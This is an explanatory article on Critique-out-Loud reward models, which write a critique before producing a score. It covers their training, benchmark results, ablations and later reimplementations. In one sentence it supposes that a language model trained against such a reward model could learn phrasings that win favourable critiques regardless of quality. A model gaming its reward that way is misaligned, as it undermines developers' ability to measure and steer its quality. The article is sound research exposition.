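# Critique-out-Loud (CLoud) reward models: writing a critique before giving a score

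## What is a CLoud reward model, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A Critique-out-Loud (CLoud) reward model is a language model that grades an AI system's response to a prompt in two steps. It first writes a critique of the response, then uses that critique as extra input to produce a single number for the response's quality. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues), a preprint dated 21 August 2024, introduced the method. Its five authors worked at MIT, UC San Diego and the software company Databricks. They presented a poster on it later that year at the Pluralistic Alignment workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

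Most reward models of the time output a number and no text. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* suggested that this limited how well such models could tell a good response from a bad one.

### What reward models are for

Developers want language models to have qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, but nobody can write those qualities down as a formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons instead. A person, or sometimes a strong AI model, sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other is a vague statement that light interacts with the atmosphere. The prompt, the chosen response and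 the rejected response together make up a preference pair.

A reward model is trained on many such pairs to score how good a response to a prompt is. It is used in place of the annotators because training generates more responses than they could judge. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which developers copy the original language model, train the copy to predict which of two texts people would prefer, and then use a reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the original model so that its responses get higher scores from the copy.

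Mistakes in the reward model therefore matter a good deal, since the algorithm pushes the language model towards responses that score well, whether or not they deserve to. As training goes on, the language model also drifts towards responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*).

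A simpler use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which involves no further training of the language model. A developer samples N responses to the same prompt, scores each with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the user gets the second. Ankner and colleagues used best-of-N, with N up to 16, as a proxy for the quality a language model could reach if it were optimised against the reward model. This takes much less compute than a full reinforcement learning run, but it is a less demanding test because the reward model scores only responses that an unmodified language model would produce.

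### The classic reward model

A language model consists of a large pretrained network and a small output layer on top. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The output layer, or language-modelling head, turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). To build a classic reward model, developers replace the language-modelling head with a reward head, a small layer that maps the hidden state to a single number. The prompt and response go through the network together in a single pass, called a forward pass, and the reward head then outputs the score.

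The score gets its meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response, y⁻ for the rejected one, and r(x, y) for the score. The formula gives the probability that a judge prefers y⁺ as σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs:

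loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose the model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected response 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model's estimate of the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is σ(0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The pairs the model currently ranks wrongly have the most influence on these adjustments.

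The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability as any other pair 0.8 apart, so a score on its own has no natural unit or zero point. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences. A probability is at least a suitable output for preference data, because annotators often disagree. Lambert and colleagues report that on some older preference datasets, this disagreement limits the accuracy of any reward model to 60–70%.

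RewardBench, a benchmark built by Lambert and colleagues, avoids much of that noise by using pairs in which one response is better for a verifiable reason. The model passes an item if it gives the better response the higher score, so guessing gets 50%. Classic reward models did badly on some of these pairs. In one subset, the rejected response is a decent answer to a slightly different prompt from the user's. Starling-RM-34B, a fairly large classic model, chose correctly on only 31.3% of those pairs, but on 91.9% of a set of more ordinary chat comparisons. Presumably, a model with these scores has learned what good answers tend to look like but doesn't check closely whether they answer the prompt.

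### Judges that reason in text

With LLM-as-a-judge, by contrast, a developer gives an ordinary language model written instructions for judging, along with the prompt and one or more responses, and asks for a verdict in words. Lambert's textbook reprints a well-known set of instructions from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Under these instructions, the model compares two responses, writes a short explanation, and only then names the winner or declares a tie. It must not let the order or length of the responses influence its decision.

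An LLM judge has two advantages over a reward model that outputs only a number. Developers can change its criteria by rewriting the instructions, without retraining, and anyone can read its explanation. Ankner and colleagues acknowledged both advantages but wrote, citing the RewardBench leaderboard, that LLM judges generally did worse than classic reward models at picking the preferred response from a pair.

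In the RewardBench results published in 2024, the best open judge, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 75.4. The best reward model overall, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0 with roughly a ninth of the parameters and without writing any text. This doesn't show that writing text hurts, because the two models also differ in their training. Llama-3-70B-Instruct is a general chat model prompted to act as a judge, whereas ArmoRM was trained specifically to score responses. The obvious thing to try is a model that writes text like the judge but is trained to score responses like the reward model.

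The gap has since narrowed. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor with mostly new prompts, a classic 8B model still ranks first with 84.1, but a judge built on a 72B model follows at 82.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5. For reasoning tasks, the order may even be reversed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that in some reasoning settings, models that write text usually beat those that only output a score when both start from the same base model. The CLoud paper's remark about LLM judges is therefore best read as a description of mid-2024.

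### The authors' hypothesis

Ankner and colleagues attribute the weakness of classic reward models to their reliance on a single forward pass. Because a forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, a classic model gets no more sequential steps to find a subtle bug in a program than to approve a friendly greeting. Any reasoning it does must happen implicitly within those layers.

Generating text removes that limit. Each new token takes another forward pass, which can draw on all the tokens before it. A 300-token critique therefore adds about 300 passes and leaves a written record of what the model found. "Critique-out-Loud Reward Models" compares this to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The paper's hypothesis was that a reward model would benefit in the same way from writing down its assessment before giving a score.

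Writing a critique could help a reward model through the additional computation or through the critique's content, and either could help without the other. One could separate the two effects by replacing the critique with meaningless filler of the same length. Ankner and colleagues compared CLoud models with classic ones, and compared different ways of training and sampling from CLoud models, but they did not run that experiment.

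The hypothesis predicts only that, with the same base model and preference data, a reward model that writes a critique first should do better than one that doesn't. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* made this comparison at two model sizes and reported gains at both. A model can evidently still do well on RewardBench without writing anything. ArmoRM, which writes no critiques, got 97.3% on the benchmark's reasoning section, where many of the pairs are pieces of code that differ by only a token or two.

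Ankner and colleagues added a second argument in their workshop abstract. They wrote that a classic reward model typically learns the average preference of a group of people, while a CLoud model can represent a diverse set of preferences more faithfully because its critique can reason about several of them. This is plausible, but the results in the abstract don't test it. They report accuracy on RewardBench and win rates on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts, and neither measures how well a model represents the preferences of people who disagree.

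### One scoring pass, step by step

A CLoud reward model keeps the language-modelling head that a classic reward model throws away, and adds a reward head beside it. Both heads sit on the same network. Scoring a response goes like this:

1. The prompt x and the response y go into the network.
2. The language-modelling head writes a critique c, token by token, as a chatbot would write a reply.
3. The network processes the prompt, the response and the critique together, and the reward head outputs one number, r(x, y, c).

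The formula for the score changes only by adding c, the response's critique. The model can therefore still be trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the practical reason for keeping a reward head rather than asking the model to write "7 out of 10". The reward head can also output any number, so it can give different scores to two responses that would both get a written 7. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, still make this case for combining written reasoning with a reward head. The language-modelling head needs training too, because a pretrained network doesn't write useful critiques unprompted. CLoud first trains it on critiques from a much larger model.

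A CLoud reward model evaluates one response at a time. In the code on the authors' Hugging Face model card, *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models (CLoud)*, the user passes in prompts and responses and gets back a critique and a reward for each. To compare two responses, the user scores them separately and checks which reward is higher. This suits best-of-N, where sixteen responses need sixteen critiques and no head-to-head comparisons, and the order of the responses can't affect the result. But the critique can't include the fact that the other response explained something better, because the model isn't given both.

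In an example that Ankner and colleagues drew at random from RewardBench, a user asks what "perfect information" means in the strategy game *Into the Breach*. The smaller CLoud model, built on Llama-3-8B, praises the definition in both responses and criticizes both for not explaining how the game achieves perfect information. The critiques differ mainly because the one for the rejected response calls two of its three paragraphs more or less superfluous. The chosen response gets 0.0170 and the rejected one −0.0215. RewardBench counts this as a correct answer, but the difference is tiny. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply a probability of about 51% that a judge would prefer the chosen response.

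In the paper's other random example, the user asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The chosen response correctly finds −2. The rejected response gets −1, which doesn't satisfy the equation, because of a sign error in the quadratic formula. Neither model's critique identifies the error. The 8B model writes that −1 is the only valid solution, and the 70B model writes that the answer is correct. Yet both models give the right solution the higher score, 0.0027 against −0.0149 for the 8B model and 0.0193 against 0.0046 for the 70B model. The reward head has access to the prompt and the response as well as the critique, so the scores may reflect the error or some difference in style that the critique doesn't mention. One example can't show how often this happens.

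## How are the critiques and the score trained?

A CLoud reward model has to learn to critique responses as well as score them, but ordinary preference data contains no critiques. Ankner and colleagues therefore built a dataset of preference pairs in which each response has a written critique, c⁺ for the chosen response y⁺ and c⁻ for the rejected response y⁻.

### The training data

"Critique-out-Loud Reward Models" takes its prompts from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, which together cover general chat, instruction following and reasoning. UltraInteract is almost twice as large, so the paper uses a random sample of it to give the two datasets equal shares. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, wrote two new responses to each prompt to replace the datasets' own, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which is about fifty times larger, picked the better one.

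No human judged these pairs, so the reward model learns to predict the 405B model's preferences. Because the same small model wrote both responses, the reward model can't get a low loss by recognising a stronger chatbot's style, as it could if a strong and a weak chatbot had written one response each.

The 405B model also wrote the oracle critiques, which serve as examples for the CLoud model to imitate. Ankner and colleagues treat these as an approximation of human critiques, which they would ideally have used. Their instructions ask the 405B model to analyze in detail, step by step, how well the response answers the user. It should consider whether the response is helpful (which includes being correct), relevant and concise, and point out any important information that is missing. It needn't be polite, but it must not give a numerical score. Ankner and colleagues don't explain why scores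 are banned, but presumably the reward head could learn to copy a rating such as "8 out of 10" and ignore the rest of the critique.

The 405B model is given only one response and no preference label when it writes a critique. It therefore can't make up faults to justify a choice it has already made, and it works from the same information that a CLoud model has when scoring. However, a critique can conflict with the label. The 405B model might choose response A over B in a direct comparison but criticize A more harshly when given each alone. Ankner and colleagues describe no step that removes such pairs.

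### Three stages

Training starts from the Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B base models, which have had no chat training, and goes like this:

1. Fine-tune the base model to write critiques like the oracle's.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write its own critique of every response in the dataset, and replace the oracle critiques with these.
3. Add a reward head and train the whole model on the new dataset, both to write critiques and to score responses.

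The authors' Hugging Face model card gives the commands for each training stage. Developers can skip the second stage by downloading the self-generated critiques that the authors released.

In the first stage, the model reads the prompt, the response and the beginning of the oracle critique, and has to predict the critique's next token. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of both critiques:

L_SFT = −Σ log p(c⁺ₜ | x, y⁺, c⁺₍<ₜ₎) − Σ log p(c⁻ₜ | x, y⁻, c⁻₍<ₜ₎)

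Here cₜ is the t-th token of a critique, c₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it, and SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while one it gave a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The loss measures how well the model predicts the oracle's wording and has no separate term for accuracy. In the sentence "the final answer is correct", the loss weights "final" and "correct" equally, even though the truth of the whole critique may depend on "correct".

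In the second stage, the fine-tuned model samples a critique ĉ for each response. The prompts, responses and preference labels stay the same, but training no longer uses the oracle's critiques.

The third stage minimises a joint loss:

L_CLoud = L_RM + λ · L_SFT

L_RM is the Bradley-Terry loss of a classic reward model, with the critiques as extra input: −log σ(r(x, y⁺, ĉ⁺) − r(x, y⁻, ĉ⁻)). L_SFT is the text loss from the first stage, computed here on the self-generated critiques. The weight of L_SFT relative to L_RM is λ.

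Ankner and colleagues keep the text loss to preserve the model's ability to write critiques and to stop it from overfitting to scoring. The two heads share one network, so training on L_RM alone would change the network without constraining the text it produces. The targets for the text loss are samples of the model's own earlier writing, which on average it predicts best by not changing how it writes. The loss therefore keeps the model close to the critic from the first stage but doesn't make it a better one.

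The authors tried several settings for both kinds of model and kept the best:

| Model | Learning rate | Passes over the data | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic 8B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | none |
| CLoud 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 5/4 |
| Classic 70B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | none |
| CLoud 70B | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 3/4 |

The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, so CLoud's final stage makes smaller adjustments than classic training. The search for λ covered only 3/4, 1 and 5/4, and the two chosen values are the lowest and the highest. This is hard to interpret, because larger models may need less of the text loss, or the choice of λ may hardly matter.

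Tuning both kinds of model makes the comparison fairer, but the CLoud models still get more supervision. A classic model learns only which response in each pair the 405B model preferred, while a CLoud model first learns to reproduce the 405B model's detailed analysis of both responses. Some of CLoud's advantage could come from this extra supervision rather than from writing a critique when scoring. A classic reward model built on the network that had already learned to write critiques would be a natural control, but the paper doesn't include one.

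### Why the reward head learns from the model's own critiques

The second stage replaces the critiques of a 405B model with those of the much smaller CLoud model, because the 405B model isn't available when the CLoud model scores a response. The reward head then has only its own model's critique to work from.

If the reward head is trained on oracle critiques that usually catch errors in code, it learns to treat a critique without complaints as a sign that the code works. The 8B model misses more errors, so its critiques will often contain no complaints when the code is broken, and the head will give these responses high scores. The oracle critiques are also unusually informative about the labels, since the same model produced both. A reward head trained on self-generated critiques is exposed to their missed errors during training and can learn how much to rely on them.

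Ankner and colleagues tested this by minimising the same joint loss on the oracle critiques. They call this off-policy training, and they call training on self-generated critiques on-policy training. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where the policy is the model in training and on-policy data is data it produced itself. Compared with on-policy training, off-policy training lowered average accuracy on RewardBench by 5.60 percentage points at 8B and 3.03 points at 70B. When the reward models picked the best of 16 responses to prompts from ArenaHard, it lowered the win rate by 3.31 points at 8B and 1.56 points at 70B. On-policy training was better in every RewardBench category at both sizes, except Chat-Hard at 70B.

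These are large effects compared with CLoud's advantage over classic reward models, which was 4.65 points of RewardBench accuracy at 8B. By these figures, CLoud models trained on oracle critiques scored about one point below the classic model at 8B and almost three points above it at 70B. In the best-of-16 test, where CLoud's advantage was only 1.84 points at 8B and 0.89 at 70B, the off-policy models did worse than the classic ones at both sizes. So writing a critique before scoring isn't enough to produce the gains, and the reward head also has to be trained on the kind of critique it will get.

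The smaller drop in accuracy at 70B fits this explanation, since a 70B model's critiques should be closer to the oracle's, but two model sizes give only weak support. The experiment also changes two things at once, because L_SFT uses the same critiques as L_RM. During the final stage, the off-policy models keep learning to imitate the oracle's critiques, while the on-policy models learn to imitate their own. The mismatch in the reward head's input seems much more likely to have caused the drop, but the ablation doesn't isolate its effect.

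Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, made the opposite choice for a 7B reward model that judges responses about images and video. Their model learns to write critiques and to score at the same time, using explanations that human annotators wrote and GPT-4o expanded. The scoring head trains only on these expanded explanations (teacher forcing) to avoid the model's own critiques, which are poor early in training. CLoud doesn't have this problem because it adds the reward head after fine-tuning the critic.

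On a test of 170 pairs, Zhang and colleagues' model ranked 85% correctly with its own critiques, against 75% for a version that never learned to write any. So teacher forcing didn't cancel the benefit of critiques here, although it did for the 8B CLoud model on RewardBench. When the model was given the annotators' explanations at test time, accuracy rose to 93%. Part of that 8-point gap may come from the mismatch that CLoud's second stage is meant to remove. Part must come from the human explanations, which are better and were written by the people whose rankings the model has to predict. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version on self-generated critiques, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

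CLoud's remedy is only partial, because the fine-tuned model writes its critiques once, before the final training stage, which then changes the network. The reward head therefore learns from critiques by a slightly older version of the model than the one it will work with. Lee and colleagues raise this objection to all methods that train on a fixed set of critiques, including self-generated ones, which they describe as "increasingly off-policy as training progresses". In strict on-policy training, the current model would write new critiques throughout, which would take much more compute. Ankner and colleagues didn't measure the drift in CLoud, but it is probably small, because training makes a single pass over the data at a low learning rate and the text loss helps keep the model close to its earlier version.

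### Wrong critiques and right scores

The algebra problem from the previous section shows what this training does and doesn't teach. The problem can be written as x = 2/x − 1. Multiplying by x and rearranging gives x² + x − 2 = 0, or (x + 2)(x − 1) = 0, so the solutions are 1 and −2, and the answer is the smaller one, −2. The rejected response uses −1 instead of 1 as the coefficient of x in the quadratic formula, gets 2 and −1, and chooses −1. Substituting −1 into the right-hand side of the original equation gives −3, not −1, so the answer is wrong.

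In its two critiques, the 70B CLoud model marks both −2 and −1 as correct. Both critiques also call the initial equation inaccurate, then give the identical equation as the correction. In the critique of the wrong response, the model rules out 2 on the grounds that it would make x negative. It also recommends checking −1 by substituting it into the original equation, but doesn't do the check, which would have exposed the mistake.

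It still scores the right response higher, but only by 0.0147. If the printed scores are the reward head's raw outputs, that difference implies a probability of σ(0.0147), or about 0.504 (barely above chance), that the right response is preferred.

The 8B model contradicts itself in one sentence, first describing 2 and −1 as both valid and then −1 as the only valid solution. Its scores also imply a probability of about 0.504. Its critique of the wrong response includes two complaints that the solutions weren't checked, and its critique of the right response includes none, which might have helped the reward head separate them. If this complaint tends to accompany worse responses in the training data, the reward head can learn to lower the score for it. A critique can therefore be useful to the reward head even when it is wrong about the answer. This can't be what separated the two responses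 for the 70B model, because both of its critiques include a request for a check.

The 70B model may have picked up on a difference in formatting. In its critique of the wrong response, it criticizes a "# Answer" heading at the end. The response printed in the paper has no such heading, so the model's input may have included formatting that the printed version leaves out. A reward head could use a cue like that without any information about whether the algebra is correct.

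All of this is consistent with how the model was trained. Its critiques only have to resemble their targets, which are the oracle's critiques at first and the model's own samples later. The 8B critique of the wrong response resembles an oracle critique because it covers concision, relevance and missing information, much as the oracle was instructed to. The preference loss changes the network that writes the critiques, but it treats the critiques themselves as fixed text, so it can't correct a false one. The model is never rewarded for writing a truer critique, or even one that leads to a better score. The reward head learns only to rank the responses, and its score need not depend on the critique. A user who reads a CLoud critique as the reason for the score may therefore be misled, even when the score is right.

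Lee and colleagues found direct evidence of such independence in LatentRM, a related model. LatentRM writes an evaluation that includes a score for each response, and a separate reward head uses the evaluation to produce the final scores. In many cases where the written scores put the best and worst responses in the wrong order, the reward head still ranked them correctly. Lee and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the reward head uses the reasoning as evidence instead of just repeating the written scores. Their view is fair if the aim is an accurate score, but this independence also makes the text a less reliable guide to the final score.

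Ankner and colleagues don't report how often a CLoud model ranks a pair correctly after writing a false critique, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate this for models that name the better response in their text. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, they compared such models' critiques with ones that people had written about the same pairs. They report that 20–30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, and 44% for a 7B model from the RM-R1 series. Correct answers with flawed reasoning were extremely rare on mathematics problems. They attribute the difference to guessing, because a model has an even chance of guessing the better of two responses but can hardly guess the answer to a mathematics problem. A CLoud model also has an even chance of ranking a pair correctly by guessing.

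In these estimates, a critique is "flawed" if it didn't match the human critique closely enough, according to Gemini 2.5 Pro. This includes critiques that make only true but trivial points, so the share with false statements is presumably lower.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, studied the same problem by breaking human explanations into separate reasons and counting how many a model also gave. The best of 19 models gave only about 40% of the reasons. In one example, a user asks for adverts of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both pick the right response, and o3 chooses it because the other is too long. o3-mini instead cites its "Under 100 Characters" label and its emoji, and gives none of the four reasons on the human list.

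The same study found that training a model only on whether its verdict is correct makes its reasons less like human ones. CLoud avoids this problem because its critiques get no reward for a correct ranking, so a lucky guess can't reinforce a bad critique. But accurate critiques get no advantage either. Later methods do reward good critiques. LatentRM rewards those that help the reward head rank responses correctly, while *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards those that correctly cover the points a human critic would make.

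## How large are the gains, and have others reproduced them?

Ankner and colleagues compared CLoud and classic reward models on two tests, training each model twice with different random seeds. CLoud did better by about five percentage points on RewardBench, but by only one or two points when the models had to pick the best of sixteen responses.

### Accuracy on RewardBench

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four categories. Chat and Chat-Hard contain answers to general requests, and Chat-Hard includes adversarial pairs in which the worse response looks good on the surface. In Safety, the model should prefer refusals for some requests and answers for others. Reasoning includes pairs of correct and buggy code.

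Averaged over the four categories, CLoud's accuracy was 4.65 points higher than the classic model's at 8B and 5.84 points higher at 70B. CLoud did better in every category at both sizes. On Chat and Safety, the 8B CLoud model beat the 70B classic model.

In the paper's charts, CLoud averages roughly 76% for the 8B model and 83% for the 70B model. It made about a sixth fewer errors than the classic model at 8B and about a quarter fewer at 70B. These are substantial improvements, but both CLoud models still scored well below ArmoRM, which scored 89.0 without writing critiques. ArmoRM was trained on different data, so the gap isn't evidence against critiques, but it suggests that the choice of training data can matter more than whether the model writes critiques.

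On Chat-Hard, the 8B CLoud model chose the better response in only about 45% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, and the classic 8B model did worse still. Accuracy below 50% means that something about the worse responses led the models to prefer them. Writing a critique weakened that preference at 8B but didn't reverse it. The 70B CLoud model chose correctly in about 58% of pairs.

Malik and colleagues note that the original RewardBench, unlike RewardBench 2, has no prompts from human users, no prompts that are new to the field and no items with more than two responses. The CLoud results predate RewardBench 2, so they don't show how well the method would do on new prompts.

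A higher RewardBench score also may not lead to a better chatbot. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, the correlation between RewardBench scores and the results of RLHF training had become negative. CLoud scored well below those models, so this finding doesn't show that its five-point gain is worthless or harmful. But the gain still needs support from a test that uses the reward model for a practical task.

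### Picking the best of sixteen

For that test, Ankner and colleagues used the 500 prompts of ArenaHard. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote between 2 and 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best one. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct then compared the pick with a response from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The win rate is how often the pick won. It varied a lot with the responses the small model happened to write, so the authors averaged it over four separate sets of responses.

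With sixteen responses to choose from, CLoud's win rate was 1.84 percentage points higher than the classic model's at 8B and 0.89 points higher at 70B. "Critique-out-Loud Reward Models" calls CLoud a Pareto improvement, meaning that its win rate was equal or higher at every number of responses tested.

The comparison holds the number of responses fixed, so it doesn't account for the extra compute CLoud uses to write critiques. Suppose a critique is as long as the response, and the compute per token is proportional to the size of the model that reads or writes it. A classic 8B model could then choose among 24 responses with the compute that the 8B CLoud model needs for 16, including the compute for writing the responses. At 70B, the classic model could choose among about 30. In the paper's algebra example, the critiques are much longer than the responses, which would make the difference larger.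 The experiments stop at 16 responses, so they don't test whether a classic model would catch up if it had these extra responses to choose from.

The gain is much smaller than on RewardBench because a better reward model adds a win only when it picks a different response and that changes the judge's verdict. On 500 prompts, 1.84 points is about nine more wins, and 0.89 points is four or five. Suppose the CLoud and classic models pick different responses for 200 of the prompts. For most of these, both picks might lose to the 70B model's response, or both might win. If CLoud's picks turn 25 losses into wins and 16 wins into losses, the net gain is nine wins. The sixteen candidates also come from the same model, so several may be about equally good, and choosing the second best instead of the best may not change the verdict.

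The two benchmarks also differ in how closely their responses resemble the training data. Both kinds of reward model were trained on pairs of responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which also wrote the ArenaHard candidates, while RewardBench has responses from many other sources. Perhaps a classic model can judge responses like those in its training data nearly as well as CLoud, and critiques help more with unfamiliar ones. Ankner and colleagues didn't test this, and the difference in how the two benchmarks are scored could be enough to explain the gap.

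The ArenaHard judge, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, had also labelled the training pairs, using ArenaHard's own instructions for comparing responses. The test therefore measures how well a reward model has learned one AI model's preferences, which may not match people's. The classic model was trained on the same labels, so this doesn't automatically favour CLoud. But CLoud was also trained on thousands of the judge's written critiques, which contain a good deal of information about its criteria. CLoud's advantage was larger on RewardBench, where the labels come from elsewhere, so the shared judge can't explain all of CLoud's gains.

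Ankner and colleagues didn't use CLoud's scores to train a language model with reinforcement learning. Such training would produce responses further from the reward model's training data, so CLoud's advantage might grow if critiques do help most with unfamiliar responses. But the language model might learn phrasings that draw favourable critiques regardless of the response's quality. Best-of-16 selection optimizes against the reward model too weakly to show which of these would happen.

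### Averaging several critiques

A classic reward model gives the same response the same score every time. A CLoud model can write a different critique on each attempt and so arrive at a different score. Ankner and colleagues tried to exploit this with self-consistency, in which the model samples K critiques of one response, scores the response with each, and takes the average:

r̄(x, y) = (1/K) · Σ r(x, y, cₖ)

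If the critiques introduce independent random errors, averaging 16 of them cuts the typical error in the score to a quarter. Averaging does not reduce an error that recurs in every critique. If the model misses the same algebra mistake every time, the wrong solution will get about the same score however many critiques are averaged.

Sampling up to 16 critiques per response raised accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning category by at most 0.70 percentage points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model. It didn't improve accuracy in the other three categories or best-of-N selection on ArenaHard, where choosing among 16 responses with 16 critiques each takes 256 critiques per prompt.

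Ankner and colleagues then repeated the analysis for the 8B model to see which reasoning problems had benefited. They used the average number of sentences in the two responses as a rough measure of how many reasoning steps a problem needs. Accuracy rose steadily with more critiques only on problems whose responses averaged one or two sentences. On problems with longer responses, accuracy fell after eight critiques. They conclude that self-consistency may suit problems with short chains of reasoning.

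Sentence count is a weak basis for this conclusion because much of the Reasoning category is code, and a complicated function may contain hardly any sentences. The group that improved could therefore be mostly programming problems, regardless of how many steps they require. It is also unclear why averaging more critiques would make the model worse on long problems, unless its single most likely critique is better than its typical one or the decline is noise.

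### Do the critiques cause the gain?

Since the base model and the preference pairs were the same, the improvement on RewardBench must come from something else in CLoud's recipe. The obvious explanation, and the one Ankner and colleagues favour, is that the model writes a critique before scoring. The improvement could also come from the extra supervision provided by the 405B model's critiques, which the paper doesn't control for.

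The text loss might also help by itself. Ankner and colleagues mention a method by Yang and colleagues (2024) that keeps a reward model's language-modelling head and trains it on the chosen and rejected responses. That model writes no critiques. The extra training is a form of regularization that discourages the network from fitting the preference labels too narrowly. CLoud's text loss has a similar role, so part of the gain might remain if the model never wrote a critique at scoring time.

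The drop in accuracy after off-policy training is some evidence that the score depends on the critique to some extent. The off-policy models had the same extra supervision and text loss, so they should have kept the benefit if it came only from those. The drop doesn't show how much a good critique adds, because bad critiques can lower a reward head's accuracy even if better ones would barely raise it.

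Differences in tuning probably matter less. For the 8B models, the authors tried three learning rates and then one, two or three passes over the data. They ran three more trials for CLoud to choose the weight of the text loss, which gave it a few more chances to do well by luck. The paper doesn't identify the data they used to compare these settings. If they used RewardBench, the scores of both kinds of model are slightly too high, CLoud's perhaps a little more so. But CLoud did best with the lowest learning rate they tried, so an even lower one might have improved it.

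These models also had little chance to learn about diverse preferences, though the workshop abstract by Ankner and colleagues presents this kind of learning as a strength of CLoud. A single AI model produced all the preference labels, so the training data contained no disagreement between people for the critiques to explain. Even if a critique described several points of view, the reward head would have to combine them into one number. Testing the claim properly would require labels from groups that disagree, and a way to check whether the critique represents each group's view correctly.

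### DeepSeek's reimplementation

In 2025, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained their own CLoud model from Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model, as a baseline for a new reward model. They also compared the new model with an LLM judge and two scalar models, one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss to score each response separately and one that compares two responses directly.

The overall score is the average of four results, one from RewardBench, two from PPE, and one from RMB. PPE, introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, has 18,593 prompts with about six responses each. Its preference part measures agreement with human choices, and its correctness part uses problems with verifiable answers. Malik and colleagues classify RMB as a test of agreement with human or AI judges.

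| Model | RewardBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| CLoud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| Scalar, one response at a time | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Scalar, two responses together | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |

Overall, CLoud performs about as well as the scalar models. On RewardBench, it beats the closest equivalent of a classic model by only 0.3 points, whereas Ankner and colleagues found gains of 4.65 and 5.84 points.

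The averages are similar, but the results on individual benchmarks differ widely. Compared with the scalar model that scores one response at a time, CLoud is 5.5 points better on RMB and 4.3 points worse on PPE's correctness problems. The loss on PPE fits poorly with the hypothesis behind CLoud, that a single forward pass is too short for careful checking. If that were so, critiques should help most on problems with a right answer, but the scalar model did better on these.

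CLoud's score also falls between those of the LLM judge and the one-response scalar model on all four tests, so it beats the scalar model only where the judge does. One might expect this from a score based partly on a written critique and partly on the response itself. It suggests that CLoud is a compromise between the two methods, whereas Ankner and colleagues had hoped it would combine their advantages.

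DeepSeek also tested self-consistency by averaging the scores from eight critiques, which raised the overall result from 68.5 to 68.8. The gain was small because the scores barely varied between critiques, leaving little random error to average out. The choice of critique apparently had little influence on the score, but this needn't contradict the original on-policy experiment. Critiques by the same model may make much the same points in different words, while a critique by a 405B model can differ from an 8B model's in what it gets right.

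This was not an exact replication, because a different model wrote the critiques for training, the training data were different, and a separate network produced the score. The last change may matter most. In the original design, the two heads share a network, so learning to write critiques also changes the representation that the reward head uses. A separate scoring network has less opportunity to benefit from that learning. If the original gain came mainly from training on critiques, it should shrink in DeepSeek's version, as it did. But a stronger base model or better preference data could also have left less room for critiques to help. DeepSeek also had less reason to tune a baseline than its own method.

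### A similar model for images and video

Zhang and colleagues' 7B model, the one most similar to CLoud outside text, ranked 85% of pairs correctly on their own test. It did much worse on VL Reward Bench, a benchmark of responses about images. *BaseReward* (2025) lists its overall accuracy there as 50.15%, about the same as guessing, compared with 71.92% for R1-Reward, another 7B model that writes an assessment first.

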